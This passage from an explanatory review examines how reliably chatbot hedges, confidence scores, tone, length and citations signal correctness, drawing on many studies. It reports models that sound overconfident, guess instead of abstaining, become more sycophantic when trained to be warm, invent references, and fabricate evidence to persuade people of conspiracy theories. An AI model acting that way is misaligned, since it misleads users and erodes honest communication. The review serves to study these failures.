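| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
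| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Average of all ten models tested | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

By default, the wording of most of the ten models was close to useless as a guide to correctness. Telling the models to hedge made the wording of all ten a better guide, which suggests that they had usable information about their own uncertainty that their ordinary answers didn't convey. But an ordinary user won't think to add such an instruction.

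The best cue also differed by model. GPT-5's numerical scores were informative but its hedges were not, while the reverse was true for Claude Sonnet 4. Across the ten models, numerical scores did better than prompted hedges about as often as they did worse. A user who finds one model's percentages reliable may therefore be wrong to trust another's. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

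Two features of the method make hedges look more informative than they are. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the measured discrimination comes from models saying "I don't know" rather than from differences in how strongly they hedge. They also discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 human ratings, including those far from the average for a given level of confidence, so the trained program understates how much real readers disagree. They note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence.

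Training can also make a model's default hedges more informative. Tao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 200 questions ten times each, and measured its uncertainty by how much its answers varied. They then trained it to answer those questions with hedges that matched its uncertainty. On a different set of questions, the AUROC of its default wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the model remained badly overconfident.

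### What a hedge means to the model that writes it

A model might use hedges consistently but give them different meanings from those people do. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that a model was sure of, a reader could learn to translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model and task, they computed the "marker internal confidence" (MIC) of each hedge, which is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it:

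MIC = (1/S) · Σ conf(s)

The sum runs over the S sentences in which the model used that hedge on that task. To get the confidence of a sentence, conf(s), the researchers had the model answer the same question K more times and had another model count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

conf(s) = 1 − (contradicting answers / K)

Suppose a model writes "I think" in four sentences, and 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% of the repeated answers contradict them. The confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the MIC of "I think" is 0.6.

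This measures consistency, not truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1 in that answer. MIC can show whether a model's hedges have stable meanings, but even hedges with perfectly stable meanings could accompany many errors.

The meanings were only moderately stable. Within one task, the MIC of a hedge differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the MIC from one task to another, the average error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its "probably" meant for one kind of question could not have relied on that meaning for another kind.

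Different hedges also tended to mean nearly the same thing. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the MICs within a task was about 8% of their mean. Larger models had more stable hedges than smaller ones, but the meanings were, if anything, closer together. Liu and Cohan also told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, and this narrowed the range of meanings further in all four.

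Most of the models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and little from differences between one hedge and another. Liu and Cohan had included the absence of a hedge as one of the ranked items. When they removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Of the five models for which they give details, only one small model kept its ranking.

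Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment clearly distinguished between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", which is a finer distinction than many models' hedges can support. If a model has been told to hedge when uncertain, as Liu and Cohan's models were, it is probably safer to treat every hedge as the same warning than to read "probably" and "possibly" as different levels of confidence.

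For seven of the models, the correlation between a hedge's MIC on a task and the model's accuracy on that task was above 0.6. Because this correlation is across tasks, it mainly shows that a model's answers vary less on the kinds of question it is good at. A reader can't use it to decide which of two hedged answers on the same subject to doubt.

### How people and models use "very likely"

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the meaning of particular phrases for people and for models. For people, they combined earlier psychological studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. For models, they collected answers containing such phrases and fitted a value to each phrase so that the values together best predicted which answers were right. Some of GPT-4o's values, fitted on a set of science questions, were far from the human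 ones.

| Phrase | Value for people | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "sure" | 0.83 | 0.839 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.710 |

Reading the last column as probabilities would be a mistake, because GPT-4o would then never have been right when it wrote "likely". All eleven values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are also multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31 and 0.839 is 26/31), as positions in a 32-place ranking would be. If they are ranks, "very likely" stood about a third of the way up GPT-4o's ranking, well below "I think". That would still be a striking mismatch, but it would not mean that answers containing "very likely" were right 35.5% of the time. The values for rare phrases are also unreliable, because the researchers fitted them on only 300 questions from each set.

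Tests of whether hedges predict correctness provide firmer evidence. When Duan and colleagues scored each of GPT-4o's hedges by the confidence people assign to it, the scores usually predicted correctness better than chance. But on a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5), so GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than its right ones. A person who relied on the wording there would have done worse than someone who ignored it. Replacing the human values with fitted ones raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others on the science questions, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72, so the models seem to use hedges in many of the same ways.

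Models do better at interpreting people's hedges. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and ten models to put numbers on statements such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's, so GPT-4o's odd use of "very likely" in its own answers probably doesn't come from a general failure to understand such phrases.

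But whether the statement was true also affected the models' numbers much more than people's, even though the question was only about how sure the speaker was. For example, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists found something "probable". In its headlines, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. Both changes moved the text closer to the truth, but they could mislead someone who relies on an AI summary to learn how sure the original writers were.

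### What an answer without a hedge means

The absence of a hedge is also a cue, and its value depends on how readily a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

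The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. If *a* is the share of questions the model knows the answer to, and *g* is the share of the rest on which it guesses wrongly, then the share of its answers that are right is *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)·*g*). The table applies this formula to the published guessing rates, for two levels of knowledge chosen only as examples.

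| Guessing rate | Answers that are right, if the model knows 60% | Answers that are right, if the model knows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 72% | 42% |
| 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 75% | 46% |
| 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 93% | 80% |
| 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 97% | 91% |

On equally difficult questions, then, the fact that a model answered rather than refused can be much stronger evidence of correctness for one model than for another. The difference grows as the questions get harder. Users can't tell from an answer which kind of model wrote it, and someone who switches from Gemini 4 Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra will see fewer refusals and could easily mistake that for greater knowledge.

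Greater knowledge might partly explain this result, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model that knows little can also have a low guessing rate if it declines most of the questions it can't answer, however many there are. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The comparison is limited because the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the models' maximum effort setting, while Google's are for high effort. The test records whether a model attempts an answer, not how confident it sounds, so some of the wrong guesses may have been hedged. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised some of the questions in October 2026, so older rates aren't directly comparable.

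Ordinary tests encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that if a test rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, guessing cannot lower a model's score, so developers have a reason to train models to attempt every question. The firm's main score for this test therefore deducts marks for wrong answers but not for abstaining.

### Scores and highlighting

Developers can also show uncertainty next to the text rather than in its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, split into four groups of 48. All had degrees and had used language models, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they read a response from a small version of GPT-4o, which was right on four of the eight. They could also open links in the response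 or search the web.

One group saw only the response. A second group also saw a single uncertainty percentage that the model supplied. A third group saw a diagram that split the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score on each part. A fourth group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading on words to which the model had given a lower probability.

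Word-level shading, meant to show uncertainty, made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for the group with no uncertainty display. Agreement rose by about the same amount when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading mainly made people more willing to accept responses. In a rough calculation from these averages, the acceptance bias c moves from −0.49 to −0.69, while d′, which measures how well people distinguished right responses from wrong ones, rises from 0.90 to 1.02, a small difference that could easily be chance.

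Villavicencio and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that people took the unshaded words, usually the majority, as confirmed. That would be a mistake, because a word's probability depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the claim is to be true. A model that could equally well write "drug" or "medicine" will give each a lower probability, even if it would state the same fact either way. Participants disagreed about the shading, and some described it as a guide to where to check.

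Because the AI was right half the time, the extra agreement barely changed people's accuracy, which was 64.8% with the shading and 65.7% without it. If people had accepted right and wrong responses at the rates seen in this study, but from an AI that was right 90% of the time, the shading would have raised their accuracy from about 79% to 84%. With an AI that was right 30% of the time, the shading would have lowered their accuracy from about 59% to 56%.

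The diagram with step-level scores did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, versus 55.7% for the group with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, versus 34.2%. The paper gives different click rates in different places, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their final answers (3.96 versus 4.25 on a five-point scale), which would normally be a reason to check more. One of them said that checking was unnecessary because the tool had summarised all the key information.

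That remark suggests that the diagram, rather than the scores, may have replaced outside checking. The experiment can't separate the two because each group saw both a different layout and a different kind of score. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted this because each level of detail needs its own way of measuring and displaying uncertainty.

The single percentage also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, to 4.09, without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw it had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, at 61.7%, but none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Every group rated their confidence in the AI's responses about the same, despite the changes in agreement and checking.

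The scores may not have been accurate enough to help. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select responses with accurate scores because they wanted to reproduce what current methods give users, and those methods are often overconfident about wrong answers. They don't report how well the scores separated the four right responses from the four wrong ones. Their results are therefore much better evidence of how people use confidence scores than of whether the scores track correctness.

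The step-level display may have helped people choose which responses to check. People who saw it searched the web on 33.9% of questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group with no display showed no significant difference. The step-level group checked less often overall, but a larger share of its checks were on wrong responses. Even so, its accuracy was 64.6%, no better than that of people with no display, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle by searching. One participant who reported searching carefully and being very confident in the final answers got half of them right.

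## Fluent, long and friendly answers

Most chatbot answers carry no confidence score and few hedges, but readers still form an impression from how easily the text reads, how long it is and how friendly it sounds. People tend to treat information that is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency, as more likely to be true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true. In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer described similar effects on many kinds of judgment, whether the ease came from legible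 type, simple wording or other sources.

### Why polish was a better guide with human authors

Ease of reading is a somewhat useful cue when the author is human. Someone who can explain a drug interaction clearly usually understands it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem.

A language model can write grammatical, well-organised prose whether or not its facts are right. Suppose 80% of accurate articles by human authors are well written, compared with 40% of inaccurate ones. Good writing then has an AUROC of 0.70 as a guide to accuracy. If a chatbot writes well in 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.50, and a reader who judges by the prose will accept nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

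An early Purdue University study examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), the answers were wordier than human ones and 52% contained wrong information, but people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. Current models make far fewer programming mistakes, so the 52% figure is out of date.

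### What a friendly manner does to readers

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people more likely to believe false health information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt from a list and received an answer containing false information, written in a more or a less conversational style. One answer said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition.

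The experiment also compared four ways of handling verification. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to press a button to check the answer before continuing, a third could choose whether to press it, and a fourth had no way to check. Nearly half of those who had a choice checked. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, so the icon alone did not lower trust.

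People who chose to press the button may already have doubted the answer, so the compulsory button is the fairer test of the effect of checking. Because every answer contained false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at spotting errors or just more willing to believe anything.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also included right answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, and showed each person three right and three wrong answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. For half of the design, the chatbot rewrote its neutral answers in a warm style without changing the content. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web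 or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a chatbot, both when it was wrong (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.030) and when it was right (odds ratio 1.9, p = 0.057), though only the first result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues present the increased agreement with wrong answers as a danger of friendly chatbots. A person with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one when it was wrong, and about 66% when it was right. This looks like a change in acceptance bias, with no sign that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the two chatbots.

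The evidence that warmth had any effect is also fairly weak. The odds ratio for wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9, and an analysis of all the answers together found a smaller, statistically non-significant effect (p = 0.077). The contrast between the chatbots was modest, with people rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.

Whether people checked an answer seemed to depend more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for every question and 63 never did. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. People were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Those who reported less trust in chatbots checked more, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the chatbot's mistakes may have influenced their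 trust.

Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy, while consulting other AI tools did. The choice of questions may explain some of this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could therefore easily have turned up the same wrong answer.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, conclude from an experiment with a difficult quiz that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for warmth, since a chatbot can be polite without using emojis or emotional language. It is, however, evidence against a general rule that pleasant chatbots make people careless.

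In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. They found answers with a more positive tone and richer content more credible, but differences between participants, including how far they already accepted the scientific consensus, mattered more. Wang did not assign the tone of the answers at random, so people who were already receptive may have had friendlier conversations.

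### Whether warmth and length go with accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that five models were less often right after being trained to be warmer, which is a reason not to trust answers more because they are friendly. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four models with publicly available weights on the rewritten responses.

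The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The increase reported in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than any of these averages.

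The gap in error rates between warm and original models also depended on what the user said. It widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed deference or admiration. When the user added a wrong belief to the question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

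To check whether further training of any kind would make the models less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, unemotional style. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warmth training therefore seems to have changed how the models answered rather than what they knew. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being kind often conflicts with being honest in the human conversations that models learn from.

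A reader could learn little from a warm tone about whether an answer is correct. Suppose someone sees equal numbers of answers from an original model with a 20% error rate and from its warm version with a 27.4% error rate. By a rough calculation, using warmth as a sign of correctness would give an AUROC of about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

The result also depends on how developers make a model warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the models to be warm, errors tended to rise less, and less consistently. All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make models friendly without the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists.

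In their data, longer answers were slightly more accurate. The error rate was 0.32 points lower for every 100 extra characters, after adjusting for the model, the task and the warmth training. The original models' answers averaged 877 characters, so an answer twice that long would have an error rate about 2.8 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters, but the difference in length explains less than half a point of their 7.43-point increase in errors.

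Length therefore tracks correctness in these data, but only very weakly. Some of the relationship may reflect the questions, since a model may write more on subjects it knows well. The models trained to be direct and concise were about as accurate as the originals or better, so accuracy doesn't require longer answers. Readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gave length more weight than this weak relationship justifies.

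### Whether truth shows through a fluent argument

Even if a chatbot argues as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one, readers might notice that one argument is weaker. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the correct conclusion.

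The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the chatbot had permission to lie. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction and what share of the chatbot's supporting claims the fact-checking system rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
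|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the share of false claims was two to five times higher when the chatbot argued for a theory than when it argued against one, but the chatbot changed people's beliefs by about as much. The results are consistent with only a small average advantage for truth, at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second. Each conversation contained about a dozen specific factual claims about the theory, more than most people could check while chatting.

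People's opinions of the chatbot were also a poor guide to its accuracy. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and more informative than the arguments against them, and found both chatbots about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the chatbot arguing for a theory was also agreeing with them.

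The experiments show that large differences in accuracy can have little effect on the average reader when both sides are well written. All the chatbots wrote fluently, so we can't tell how much fluency added to their persuasiveness. The participants were all undecided at the start, so committed believers or sceptics might respond differently.

Arguments for the truth did produce very large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Some of this difference may come from the 100-point scale. Average belief started at about 55, so it had more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not have risen by 40.

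Corrections also favoured the truth. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This suggests the damage may not last, but the correction came immediately and combined an admission of deception with another fluent argument, so it doesn't show that people can recognise the truth unaided. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims that chatbots had made while arguing against a theory, and the drop in belief persisted.

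That experiment used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracies by 16.1 points, even though 88.6% of its claims in support of them were false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82.1% false claims, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points with 40.7%. The most accurate of these three was the most persuasive, which might mean readers noticed some of the falsehoods, but three models that differ in many other ways are too few to show this. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

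Truth had the clearest advantage in what people said they would post online. Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After one argued for it, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, but neither increase was statistically significant. There was no clear change with Gemini 3 Pro.

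Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. But participants may have hesitated because conspiracy theories have a bad reputation, without noticing anything wrong with the argument. The posts were also only an exercise, and nobody published them.

In the third experiment, the advantage for truth came mostly from the chatbot. Telling it to use only accurate claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but about as effective at countering them. It failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect.

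The AI could mislead people with accurate claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the first two experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. A reader who checked each claim could have found most of them true and still accepted a false conclusion.

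## Citations

A citation in an AI answer seems to show that the source exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the sentence is true. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example in which only some of these hold. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a medical article by its identification number. The number belongs to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, although the 91% figure was roughly right. Someone who checked only that the link worked would have trusted an irrelevant source, while someone who read the article might have rejected a roughly correct figure.

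A source can also be wrong about the claim it is cited for, so citation support means only that the claim appears in the source.

### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numerals, and moving the mouse over one revealed a web address. Some people got relevant addresses, the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random addresses from other participants' questions.

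Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the other four had no measurable additional effect.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. This is unsurprising, because random and relevant citations looked identical until participants moved the mouse over them, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). The statistical evidence is also weaker than the claim. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but making them random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives that gain a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. They directly compared random citations with none only for the answers people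 had checked, and found no significant difference.

The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Even if trust had dropped by a full point on every answer that people checked, the average would have fallen by only about 0.1. Some of the penalty may come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. The best-supported result is therefore that a citation number slightly raises trust among people who mostly don't look at the source. The researchers did not score the answers for correctness, so the experiment measures only how citations affect trust.

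### How often people check

Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 moved the mouse over at least one during their ten questions. This included 59 of the 101 people shown five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 shown one. An address shows where a claim supposedly comes from but not what the page says, so people read sources for at most 9.8% of the answers, and probably far fewer.

People who checked an answer trusted it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check. But participants rated their trust after seeing the answer and any addresses, so an odd-looking address could also have caused the doubt. Finding a random address did not measurably lower trust in later answers.

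People check citations more often when they have a reason to. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people answering hard medical questions opened links on more than half of them when they saw no uncertainty display. Everyday searching is probably more like Ding and colleagues' experiment. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis as evidence that Google users rarely check AI summaries against their sources, but gives no figure.

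### Which citations win votes

People can also show how much they value citations by choosing between answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks and analysed them with an extended Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner from the strength of the two models and the features of their answers:

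log(odds that A beats B) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · (feature of A − feature of B)

The coefficient γ, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, was 0.209 for the number of cited sources. A one-unit difference on the researchers' normalised scale therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.23, which raises a 50% chance to 55%.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI model read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either would raise a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

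Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The votes are consistent with that, but the citations were not randomly assigned. Users also preferred longer answers (0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind. And voters would have had to read closely to notice many of the "irrelevant" citations, since some led to loosely related pages and others went with claims that differed subtly from the page's content.

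Voters also tended to favour answers slightly if they cited technology sites, blogs or social media, and to disfavour them slightly if they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

### Why researchers vote differently

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. They started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

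| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general users) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers penalised citations that did not support the claim about as much as they rewarded citations that did. The effects are modest, since the coefficient of −0.154 for unsupportive citations lowers a response's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 46%. On Search Arena, the coefficient for such citations was positive.

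Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, along with 169 comparisons by experts from another collection, ResearchQA. They measured the variety of an answer's citations by their entropy:

variety = −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source four times has a variety of 0, and one that cites four sources once each has a variety of 2.

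In the SciArena votes, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more varied was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with a standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. The ResearchQA effects were larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points, but they come from a very small sample. The preference for fewer citations seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found in the same votes. A likely reason is that Hou and colleagues held variety constant. If two answers have equally varied citations, the one with more of them tends to cite the same sources repeatedly, and readers may have disliked the repetition. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the citations supported the claims, so their analysis doesn't independently confirm that researchers prefer answers whose citations do.

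Expertise, access to the sources and the type of task could each explain why the researchers voted differently. Someone who works in a field may recognise a paper by its authors and year and know what it found without opening it. The researchers also had access to the cited sources, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Ding and colleagues' participants could reveal an address by moving the mouse and seldom did.

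The task differed as well. Both models on SciArena wrote from the same 30 retrieved passages, and SciArena's researchers removed bold type, bullet points and similar formatting, so voters had fewer other features to judge by. On Search Arena, only 19.3% of questions asked for a simple fact, and for how-to questions the number of citations had no significant effect on votes. This suggests the task matters even among ordinary users. Expertise and task together seem the most plausible explanation, but the two sites differ in all three respects, so comparing their votes can't isolate the effect of each.

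The ResearchQA experts also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Readers can see this mismatch without opening the sources. It is harder to see whether a source supports a claim, and Hou and colleagues suggest helping raters judge this with clear instructions and tools that show the key passages.

Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of the ResearchQA answers and tested how this affected the preferences of four AI models acting as raters, which had no access to the sources. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, although it would mislead any reader who tried to check the sources.

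### Whether the source exists

An invented reference is the easiest citation fault to prove. In 2023, a court punished a New York lawyer for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often models invent web addresses. They requested each cited page and counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no past copy of the page.

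Across ten systems from 2024 and 2025, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the cited web addresses were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were apparently invented. Some of the apparently invented pages may once have existed, because the archive used to check them is incomplete. The dead addresses do not include pages that blocked the researchers' software, because most of those turned out to be live.

Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, invented 13.3% of its own, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models. The pooled figure therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.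 Google's agent also cited an average of 113 addresses per question, far more than most readers would open.

Software can now remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not determine whether another 10% to 20% of links were live, though most probably were.

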